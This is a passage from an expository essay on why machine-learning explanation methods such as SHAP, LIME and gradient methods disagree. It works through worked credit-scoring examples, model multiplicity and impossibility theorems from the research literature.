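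LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed less on the tabular data than on the photographs, where their rank correlation was 0.90 and their feature agreement 0.95. Across the tabular data and the news articles, LIME agreed most with the other methods. This doesn't seem to be a general rule. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanations of text summaries, LIME was the outlier, and its rank correlation with a gradient-based version of SHAP was only 0.15. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) compared methods across many more models and found no consistent ranking of which pairs disagree most.

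### Six answers for a linear model

Much of this disagreement would remain even if every method worked perfectly. The lender's linear model adds half a point per thousand of income and subtracts a point per percent of income spent on debt. For the refused applicant, who earns 32,000 and spends 45 percent of it on debt, the six methods give:

| Method | What the number measures | Income | Debt ratio |
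|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in score per unit | +0.5 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad | The same, averaged over noisy copies | +0.5 | −1 |
| Gradient × Input | Change per unit times her value | +16 | −45 |
| Integrated Gradients | Difference from someone with no income and no debt | +16 | −45 |
| Kernel SHAP | Difference from the average applicant | −4 | −15 |
| LIME | Difference between her bracket and the others | −6 | −20 |

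(The figure for LIME's debt attribution assumes that the artificial copies in her bracket spend 45 percent on debt on average and the rest 25 percent.)

All six are correct. Her income adds 16 points compared with having no income and subtracts 4 points compared with the average applicant's income, so even opposite signs don't show that a method is wrong. The table also reproduces the main pattern that Krishna and colleagues found among the gradient methods. Gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

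Some of these differences depend on how the lender prepares its data. If it recorded income and debt as distances from the average, Gradient × Input would give −4 and −15, the same as SHAP. Preparation can also affect one method more than another. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that sorted people's ages into bins while keeping the classifier fixed. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, which may have hidden some changes.

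### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that all six methods, along with two others, do the same kind of thing. Each replaces the model $f$ near a case $x_0$ with a simple linear model $g$, chosen to minimise an average error:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

$\xi$ is a random change to the case, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of these changes (the neighbourhood), and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features on and off and use the squared error, but they weight the combinations differently. SmoothGrad adds bell-curve noise and matches the model's slope instead of its output. The Gradient method is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients uses versions of the case scaled down towards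 zero.

The choice of neighbourhood can determine whether a feature receives any attribution. Suppose a neural network subtracts 20 points from an applicant's score as the debt ratio rises past 40 percent, within a very narrow range, and ignores the ratio otherwise. For an applicant at 45 percent, Gradient gives the debt ratio zero, because a slightly lower ratio would not change her score. If 30 percent of the background cases are above the cutoff, SHAP gives it −14, because she loses 20 points and the average background case loses 6. Gradient is therefore the one to use for checking whether a one-point reduction would help, and SHAP for explaining why she scored below average.

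Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem. It starts from the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. For the 20-point penalty, the minimum is about 10 points, because a straight line can't follow a sudden drop. Gradient's flat line is exact around 45 percent but wrong by 20 points for everyone below the cutoff.

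One proposal is to choose a method that can recover the model when the model is itself linear. This is a reasonable requirement for anyone who wants an approximation of the model, but it is less suited to a refused applicant. The gradient method recovers the linear model's weights, 0.5 and −1, but these are the same for every applicant and don't show what was unusual about her.

### Interactions and regions of agreement

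Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, study methods that, like SHAP, work by removing features. They trace disagreement between such methods to how they handle interactions and correlated features. The applicant with a debt ratio of 41 percent, short job tenure and many credit inquiries shows the effect of interactions. Her features are independent, and all three rows below use the same coalition values:

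| How the method measures a feature | Tenure | Inquiries | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal it before all the others | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average over all orders (SHAP) | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Reveal it after all the others | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Herbinger and colleagues split the data into regions within which the methods agree as closely as possible. Here the natural split is at a debt ratio of 40 percent. If the lender compares her only with applicants above 40 percent, the model has no interactions left, and all three methods give 0.25 to tenure and 0 to inquiries. The region's definition also shows the role of her debt ratio, which her SHAP values left out. This works well because the model has only one switch. A model with dozens of interactions might need too many regions for anyone to interpret.

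### How an unused feature can receive credit

Correlated features cause disagreement even within SHAP, because there are two common ways to fill in the features outside a coalition $S$. The marginal version, which the SHAP examples so far have used, draws them from the background data regardless of what is known about the applicant. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the applicant's known features:

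$$ v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.6 for applicants with high debts and 0.1 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have high debts. The lender also records overdrafts, which the model does not use. Half of all applicants have had an overdraft, including 90 percent of those with high debts. For an applicant with both, the model predicts a risk of 0.6, compared with an average prediction of 0.35.

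| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Debts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overdraft | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **SHAP value of debts** | **0.25** | **0.15** |
| **SHAP value of overdraft** | **0** | **0.10** |

Under the conditional version, learning about the overdraft first raises the expected risk by 0.2, because 90 percent of people with an overdraft have high debts. Learning about it second adds nothing. The overdraft's attribution is the average, 0.10, even though changing the overdraft would not affect the score.

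The Shapley axioms still hold because they apply to the coalition values. The overdraft changes those values, so the dummy axiom doesn't require its attribution to be zero.

### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example to argue on causal grounds that the conditional version is a mistake. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, one should therefore set it to the applicant's value and let the others vary as they usually do, as in an experiment, which gives the marginal version. Knowing that someone has an overdraft changes what a lender should expect about her debts, but entering an overdraft in one field doesn't change the debts entered in another.

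Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model on ten features to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of them, but conditional SHAP gave the other seven nonzero attributions. They also showed that conditional values computed directly from the data can give all features equal credit. This happens when every value in the data is unique, because any one feature is then enough to identify the person. Smoothing or a statistical model of the data avoids this, but adds another choice that affects the result.

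The best argument for the conditional version is that the marginal version evaluates the model on impossible applicants. It might combine a 22-year-old applicant's age with someone else's 20 years in the same job. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, argues that a model's output for such unrealistic combinations has little practical relevance. This matters because a model may behave strangely where it had no training data, and that behaviour would then affect the attribution of an ordinary applicant.

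Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between conditional and marginal values depends on the purpose. In a cancer genetics study, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 than marginal values did, because the model used some genes but not others that were closely correlated with them. A biologist looking for candidates to test wants those unused genes to get credit too. Conditional values can also show that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed.

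For loans, Chen and colleagues favour the marginal version. Using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they let each applicant set features to their average values, starting with the one ranked highest. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. But their model was linear in the log-odds of default, and in such a model the marginal SHAP value is the change from setting a feature to its average. This made the marginal ranking almost certain to do better, so the experiment is weak evidence for their argument.

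The argument is sound for a refused applicant, who is asking about the lender's model. Telling her that an overdraft contributed would be false in the sense she cares about, because clearing it would not change her score. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound" from a causal perspective. That seems too strong for the question of what a feature reveals about the likely prediction, but refused applicants rarely ask that.

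### How people choose between explanations

In the last part of their experiment, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations from different methods to 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Each pair explained the neural network's prediction for one defendant. The researchers picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most closely, but participants still said in 68 percent of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

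When Kernel SHAP was one of the two methods in a disagreement, participants preferred it two thirds of the time. The most common reason they gave was that SHAP was better for tabular data, and people who preferred LIME most often said the same of LIME. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 (86 percent) either used a rule of thumb, such as sticking to a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them. The group is small, but it is worrying that people who use these methods professionally had so little basis for choosing between them.

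A better approach is to state the question before computing anything. "Why did I score below the average applicant?" calls for marginal SHAP with a representative sample of applicants as background data. "Would a slightly lower debt ratio help?" needs only a second run of the model with the lower ratio. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. Once the question is fixed, however, some answers are wrong, such as that the overdraft affected the score. A lender can still choose whichever question yields the most convenient reasons.

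### Tests of faithfulness disagree too

Another approach is to test each explanation against the model and keep the most faithful one. Unfortunately, the tests also conflict. Suppose high debts alone give a risk of 0.5, missed payments alone give 0.3, and missed payments together with short job tenure give 0.6. The model uses the highest figure that applies, or 0.1 if none does. An applicant with all three problems has a risk of 0.6, and two explanations each name one main reason:

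| Main reason | Risk with only this problem | Risk without this problem |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Missed payments | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Explanations that name high debts do better on sufficiency, a test that keeps only the named feature and measures how much of the prediction remains. Explanations that name missed payments do better on comprehensiveness, which removes the named feature and measures how far the prediction falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with infidelity, which measures how well attributions predict changes in the model's score.

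They argue that such tests share one idea of accuracy but apply it to different claims. "High debts are enough to produce most of this risk" and "the risk would fall without the missed payments" are both true. The choice of test should therefore depend on the intended claim, which is another reason to state the question first.

Some tests also have simpler faults. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at Capital One started with correct attributions for a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them. Any good test should give steadily worse scores as the share grows, but only one of the three they tried did. Another, which alters the top features and measures the change in the prediction, ranked attribution methods differently depending on the kind of noise and the number of features altered. With one kind of noise, it ranked random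 numbers above one version of Integrated Gradients.

Running several tests helps only if they differ enough. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a comparison of many methods and tests, found that tests with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods similarly. It warns that relying on a few tests can bias the choice of method.

### Combining methods

Several researchers propose merging the explanations, for example by combining their rankings, as in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025). This can reduce noise if the methods estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, the merged result may have no clear meaning. The average of the marginal and conditional values for the overdraft is 0.05, which measures neither the overdraft's effect on the score nor what can be inferred from it about the applicant's likely risk.

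*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give similar attributions, with an adjustable setting for how closely they agree. This could be useful if it leads to a simpler model whose attributions are easier to interpret. But once a model has been trained for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

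Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because methods often share assumptions. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, but both worked by hiding the same patches of the image. One test that Barr and colleagues examined scores an explanation by its similarity to the other candidates. They point out that if most candidates are poor, the test will probably select a poor one.

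Agreement between methods can be misleading for the neural network with the 20-point penalty. Suppose an applicant with a debt ratio of 45 percent would have got the loan without the penalty. Gradient and Gradient × Input both assign her debt ratio an attribution of zero, and so does SmoothGrad if its noise is small. Half of the six methods would then show no contribution from the debt ratio, even though it was the reason for the refusal.

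## Equally accurate models that give different reasons

Income and debt ratio are correlated, because someone who earns less spends a larger share of her income on the same debt payments. A model can therefore use one in place of the other and lose little accuracy, and chance during training may determine which one it relies on. If retraining changes this, the applicant gets a different reason, even though her details, the training data and the explanation method are the same.

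As in the earlier examples, suppose applicants earn 40,000 on average and spend 30 percent of it on debt, with standard deviations of 20,000 and 12 percentage points. One model gives the average applicant 50 points and adds or subtracts 0.75 points for each thousand of income above or below the average. Another ignores income and subtracts 1.25 points for each percentage point of debt above the average. An applicant who earns 20,000 and spends 42 percent of it on debt scores 35 in both models, and the lender refuses her because she is below 40. Her SHAP values are:

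| | Income | Debt ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses income | −15 | 0 | 35 |
| Model that uses the debt ratio | 0 | −15 | 35 |
| Average of the two | −7.5 | −7.5 | 35 |

If the features have a correlation of −0.9 and repayment depends equally on both, the two models are equally accurate. Each model's scores also correlate at 0.97 with those of a model that uses both features equally, so neither looks like a mistake.

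This is a case of model multiplicity, where many models predict about equally well but work differently. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Real models seldom ignore one of the two features completely, but some training methods favour whichever feature they use first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on the debt ratio, income has less left to explain. With a correlation of magnitude 0.9, only 19 percent of the variance in income is independent of the debt ratio. In the paper's idealised calculation, the first feature ends up 5.3 times as important as the other. In its tests on artificial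 data, XGBoost used the first feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on the depth of the trees.

The randomness in XGBoost comes mostly from an optional setting that trains each tree on a random subset of the applicants and features. When Caraker and colleagues switched this setting off, 50 models with different random seeds ranked the features identically. Neural networks start from random weights, so they vary more between training runs.

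### Near-equivalent models of credit and insurance risk

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how much individual explanations depend on the choice of model. They used data on Taiwanese credit card accounts, the Give Me Some Credit data and a set of drivers' insurance records. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, using 408 configurations of logistic regression and two kinds of neural network with three random seeds each.

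They then formed two groups of near-equivalent models. One contained 100 models with the best configuration, trained on the same data and differing only in random seed. The other contained the best 36 of the 1,224 models, which could differ in type and settings and were trained on different random portions of the data. The researchers computed Shapley values for 1,000 people per dataset and reused the same samples for every model, so two models with identical outputs would have received identical explanations.

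These are the average percentages of model pairs that disagreed about a person:

| Dataset | Top three differ, new seed only | Top three differ, best 36 | Sign change in top five, new seed only | Sign change in top five, best 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card accounts | 51.1 | 79.4 | 9.3 | 54.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6 | 59.9 | 10.4 | 29.0 |
| Drivers' insurance | 43.4 | 76.6 | 0.6 | 23.6 |

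The top three features count as different if any feature is different or has the opposite sign. Some of these changes would hardly matter to an applicant. For example, the card data records repayment status separately for each month, and replacing one month's late payment with another's leaves the reason much the same. A change of sign is more serious, because someone might hear that her existing lines of credit counted against her when, under a trivially different model, they would have counted in her favour.

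The reasons changed much more often than the decisions. When the lender accepted half of all applicants, two models disagreed on whether to accept 4 to 13 percent of them. The correlation between disagreement about a person's risk and disagreement about the reasons was close to zero for the card and insurance data, and only weak to moderate for Give Me Some Credit. A lender therefore can't find the unreliable explanations just by looking for uncertain predictions.

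Changing the type of model seems to affect attributions even more than changing the seed. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and compared SHAP rankings for cases that all five put in the same class. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In data on personal income, XGBoost and logistic regression differed on at least one of the top three features for 199 of 200 people. XGBoost mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest.

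These models weren't quite equivalent. Logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate on average, and two models can predict the same class with different scores. In a further test, XGBoost models with different seeds gave identical explanations, which Thackshanaramana takes to prove that randomness in training explains none of the gap. But the models probably used XGBoost's default settings, which don't subsample, so changing the seed has no effect. Among pairs of neural networks, 34 percent had a rank correlation below 0.5.

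### One hundred models of the same card accounts

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes 100 XGBoost models trained with subsampling on the same data from 30,000 Taiwanese accounts. The models had identical settings but different seeds. Each model had a 77.4 to 78.1 percent chance of rating a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The researchers ranked 79 features in each model by the average size of their SHAP values across accounts.

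They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.98 for all features and 0.93 for the top five. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. But W was only 0.34 for six features of middling importance. One of them, an indicator that the customer was using revolving credit in a particular month, ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st.

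The 0.34 exaggerates the problem because the researchers chose those six features for having the most variable ranks. The 0.98 understates it, since it includes many features that hardly matter and rank near the bottom in every model.

Brunet and colleagues found far more disagreement on the same accounts. They didn't use tree models, which may explain part of the difference, but they also looked at individual people, and an average over thousands of accounts can stay the same while many of the explanations behind it change. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* advises lenders to take special care before giving features of middling importance as reasons for a refusal. This is sensible, but checking overall rankings isn't enough, because a feature that is unimportant overall can still be the main reason for one person's refusal.

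### When the right ranking is known

None of these experiments can show which ranking is closest to what drives default. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a blog post by two Bank of England staff members writing in a personal capacity, uses artificial data to address this question. They generated 50,000 rows with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

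Researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a model as a whole. They repeated this 500 times and compared the top ten features with the true order. With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median correlation was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the model and method, and some runs had negative correlations. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

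Cickovic and Serafino blame the explanation methods, but their experiment can't separate errors in the explanations from errors in the fitted models. The "true" ranking comes from the weights that generated the data, and a model fitted to correlated features may have learned different weights. An accurate explanation of that model would then differ from the "true" ranking. For the linear regression, SHAP values with ordinary background data are the fitted weights times each feature's distance from its average, whatever the correlations, so a wrong ranking would come mainly from the fit. The results are a good reason not to read an attribution as a fact about why people default, but they are weaker evidence that it misdescribes the lender's model.

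### A theorem about correlated features

Caraker and colleagues argue that some of this instability is unavoidable. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as the average size of its SHAP values over a dataset. They consider three requirements for a ranking of the features:

- Faithful: if $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$, the ranking places $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
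- Complete: of any two features, one ranks above the other, so there are no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Under this assumption, no ranking can meet all three requirements. The proof is short:

1. Let $f$ be a model in which income is more important than the debt ratio, and $f'$ a model in which the debt ratio is more important.
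2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is income.
3. A stable ranking then puts income first for $f'$ as well.
4. A faithful ranking has to put the debt ratio first for $f'$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had put the debt ratio first, the same contradiction would arise with $f$.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a computer proof checker. The proof is correct, but its conclusion is very close to its assumption, because one ranking can't match two models that rank the features differently. The important question in practice is when the assumption holds.

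Equally accurate models can rank two features in opposite orders if the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them in the data would leave all the statistical patterns unchanged. Swapping the two features' roles in a model then gives an equally accurate model with their importances swapped. If the training method has no built-in preference between the features, both orders of importance are equally likely.

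Correlation alone isn't enough to make the order of two features unstable. Caraker and colleagues open with the example of income and debt ratio, and call a report that names income as the main factor a coin flip. But in their own simulated credit data, these two features had a correlation of 0.99 and changed order only 8 percent of the time. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and never changed order, because one was clearly more important. In real data from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

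To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10 percent of the models ordered the two features differently from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

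They call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because testing 20 models will often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But the figure could also be too high. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. A dataset with ten such pairs, if they were independent, would have a better than even chance of being counted as unstable. A single pair is also enough for a dataset to be counted as unstable, even if neither feature matters much. The survey therefore shows that unstable pairs are common, but not that most lenders' main reasons would change.

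### From whole datasets to single decisions

The theorem concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, while a refused applicant wants to know about her own case. In a section on local attributions, Caraker and colleagues argue that individual explanations are at least as unstable on average. Their starting point is that averaging reduces variation:

$$\operatorname{Var}_f\bigl(\mathbb{E}_x|\varphi_j(f,x)|\bigr)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_f|\varphi_j(f,x)|\bigr].$$

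The left side is how much a feature's overall importance varies between models. The right side is how much the size of that feature's attribution for one person varies between models, averaged over people. This is stated for a fixed set of people and for models that differ only by seed, so the choice of model is independent of the choice of person.

This part is right, but their conclusion about rankings also assumes that the gap between two features is the same for individuals as for the whole dataset, which is often false. Suppose half of all applicants have attributions of −15 for income and −5 for the debt ratio, and the other half have the reverse. The attributions for both features have an average size of 10, so a tiny change in the model can reverse their overall order. But if retraining moves each attribution by only a point or two, every applicant keeps the same main reason. An unstable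 overall ranking therefore suggests that individual explanations may be unstable, but doesn't prove it.

The proof also applies to a single applicant if the size of each feature's attribution in her case replaces its overall importance. If two models rank her features differently, no single complete ranking can be faithful to both. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, so it has to be measured, as Brunet and colleagues did.

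Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason depended on which of 25 XGBoost models was used. That figure apparently includes anyone whose main reason differed in even one of the 25 models, and having five kinds of income with similar effects is close to the worst case for agreement between models. The most common change was between salary and bonus, which many applicants would regard as the same reason.

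### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models with different seeds, averaging each feature's importance across them, and reporting a tie when the data can't separate two features. They treat a pair as tied if the average gap in importance between the two features is less than 1.96 times its standard error. In a simulation with correlated features, pairs changed order 16 to 19 percent of the time with a single model and 3 to 4 percent of the time with averages of 25.

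The number of models needed depends on how large the average gap, $\Delta$, is compared with its standard deviation from one model to the next, $\sigma$. To get the order wrong at most 5 percent of the time, a lender needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If the gap is a third of its standard deviation, 25 models are enough. For two measures of the size of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset, perimeter and area, it was only about 0.15 standard deviations, which calls for 120 models. Averages of 25 still changed the order of those two about 30 percent of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no changes with 50, but they had only 50 models, so presumably every average of 50 was the same one.

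Averaging across models doesn't settle the order of two interchangeable features, because one average will come out slightly ahead by chance, however many models there are. Reporting the two features as tied gives a stable result.

The models also have to be trained independently. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) compared averaging over independent models with using one large boosted model that had as many trees as all of them together. The large model's attributions were the least reproducible of any method tested, because each of its trees depended on the ones before it. Averaging over independent models raised a stability score from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on Californian house prices.

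Another option is to report correlated features as a group. Caraker and colleagues suggest this, as do Cickovic and Serafino. In the example at the start of this section, income and debt ratio together contribute −15 in both models. "Your income and debts" would be a stable reason, although it wouldn't tell the applicant which of the two the lender's model used.

A lender can also check whether the near-equivalent models give similar explanations for a single applicant. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between every pair of models' explanations for that applicant. When this average was above 0.7, a further model agreed with the explanation 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when it was below 0.5. The lender could then give one explanation with some confidence when the average is high and have a person review the case when it is low.

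### Whether unused models matter

One objection is that the other models are irrelevant, because the lender used only one model to refuse the applicant and owes her an accurate account of that one. If it relied on her debt ratio, that is the reason, even if another seed would have produced a model that relied on her income. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, and that the instability appears only when someone retrains, audits or compares models.

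Hancox-Li accepts that one model's explanation is sometimes enough, for example when the audience is experienced data scientists who know that many other models were possible. But people who are refused credit tend to take an explanation as a justification. They expect it to rest on a real pattern, such as people with high debts defaulting more often, and not on an arbitrary choice among a hundred equally good models. Hancox-Li argues that giving them one explanation without mentioning the others would be "a form of miseducation".

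A lender that can choose among equally accurate models could also abuse that choice by picking the one with the most acceptable reasons. Hancox-Li cites research on the COMPAS data in which models that relied less on criminal history relied more on race, and vice versa. An organisation could select a model in which race appears unimportant and then explain that model accurately.

The objection is right that the explanation has to describe the model that made the decision. If the lender used the model based on the debt ratio, it would be false to tell the applicant that her income contributed −7.5, because a higher income would not have changed her score. The averaged attribution in the table describes neither of the two models. The remedy of Caraker and colleagues has the same problem, because they deliberately leave the lender's model unchanged and average only the explanations. When someone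 needs to know about the particular model, they recommend giving its SHAP values with a warning, alongside the average.

An accurate reason can still be arbitrary. If the model used the applicant's debts only because of its random seed, she can fairly ask why the lender let chance decide what counted against her. Explaining the model's decision can't resolve that complaint, because the complaint is about how the lender chose the model.

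A lender could deal with both problems by basing the decision on the average of the models' scores. SHAP satisfies the linearity axiom, so the attribution for the average score equals the average of the models' attributions if they all use the same background data. In the example, the applicant would still score 35, and −7.5 for each feature would now accurately describe the model that refused her. Raising her income to the average would add 7.5 points, and so would lowering her debt ratio to the average. The lender would have to run and maintain many models instead of one, and its choice between trees, neural networks and logistic regression could still affect the reasons.

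## What an applicant can infer from an attribution

In a linear model, an attribution is a good guide to which changes would raise an applicant's score. The applicant refused with a score of 31 has −15 for her debt ratio and −4 for her income. Bringing her debt ratio down to the average would add 15 points and take her past the threshold of 40, while bringing her income up to the average would take her only to 35. To work this out, she needs to know the threshold, the averages in the background data, and that the model is linear. The lender could easily tell her the threshold and the averages. But complex models are usually not linear, and the inference can then fail even if the lender computes the SHAP values perfectly.

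### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferences from an attribution can fail badly. Their theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy linearity and efficiency (which the paper calls completeness), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the applicant doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this requirement.

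Suppose an applicant wants to know whether slightly less debt would raise her score. She needs a rule for getting from the attributions to an answer, such as "yes if the attribution for debt is negative". The rule's sensitivity is the probability that she answers yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the probability that she answers no when the truth is no. Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For any such guesser the two add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the attributions is sure to do better:

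$$\inf_{f\in H_1} h(\phi(f,x))+\inf_{f\in H_0}\bigl[1-h(\phi(f,x))\bigr]\le 1.$$

Here $h$ is the probability that she answers yes after seeing the attributions $\phi$, $H_1$ is the set of models in which less debt would help, and $H_0$ is the set of models in which it would not. Each infimum is the value for the model on which her rule does worst.

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the score depends only on the debt ratio, and the applicant, at 45 percent, scores 31. A fifth of past applicants are within five percentage points of her, spread evenly on both sides. Within that range the score follows a straight line through 31, so its average there is 31 whether the line slopes up or down. If $m$ is the average score of everyone outside the range, completeness fixes her attribution at

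$$31-(0.2\times 31+0.8\,m)=0.8\,(31-m).$$

The slope has dropped out, and $m$ can be anything:

| Effect of slightly less debt | Average score outside the range | Attribution for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her score | 51 | −16 |
| Raises her score | 11 | +16 |
| Lowers her score | 51 | −16 |
| Lowers her score | 11 | +16 |

If she answers yes with probability $h$ on seeing −16, she is right with probability $h$ under the first model and $1-h$ under the third, and these probabilities add up to 1. With several features, linearity allows the same adjustment to each attribution separately. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better decision, and to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

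This worst-case result shows that each rule does no better than guessing on at least some models, but not how common those models are. The linear lender's model isn't one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues note, however, that researchers have also seen many explanation methods fail in practice.

Deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. A lender that wants to know whether a debt ratio of 40 percent would have been enough can enter 40 percent and look at the score.

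The theorem doesn't cover LIME or the plain gradient, because neither is complete. The gradient shows which way a very small change would move the score, but it misses cutoffs further away, such as the penalty above 40 percent. Knowing more about the model can also help the applicant. If the lender guarantees that more debt never raises a score, she knows the direction of debt's effect before she sees any attribution. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) separates this kind of usefulness from faithfulness, since an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still reveal nothing beyond the prediction.

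### An irrelevant feature in first place

A feature can rank first even when changing it could not alter the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four yes-or-no features, which fits a lender with an unusual policy. The lender wants some record of repayment but not several debts, so it approves people who have never defaulted and have exactly one of three products: a credit card, a car loan or a mortgage. It refuses a woman who has never defaulted and has none of the three products. It would still have refused her if she had defaulted, but would have approved her if she had any one of the products.

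If all 16 combinations of features are equally common in the background data, the lender approves 3 in 16 people (0.1875). The table shows how much each feature moves the predicted chance of approval, on average, when SHAP reveals it after a given number of other features. The car loan and the mortgage have the same figures as the credit card.

| Features already known | No default | No credit card |
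|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1875 | +0.0625 |
| One | +0.25 | +0.0417 |
| Two | +0.25 | −0.0833 |
| All three others | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+0.1719** | **−0.1198** |

The woman's clean record has the largest SHAP value, although it makes no difference to her refusal. The row for "all three others" shows no effect, but it has only a quarter of the weight. In the other rows, the refusal isn't yet certain, so a clean record still improves her chances.

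SHAP can reasonably be defended here. Half of the people in the background data have defaulted, so her clean record does count in her favour compared with them. If she looked only at the features with negative values, she would find exactly the three that matter. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this argument from signs, and their survey of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features gives them some support. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features whose values together guarantee the decision but would not if any one feature were removed from the set. In 11.65 percent of the functions, there is at least one case in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

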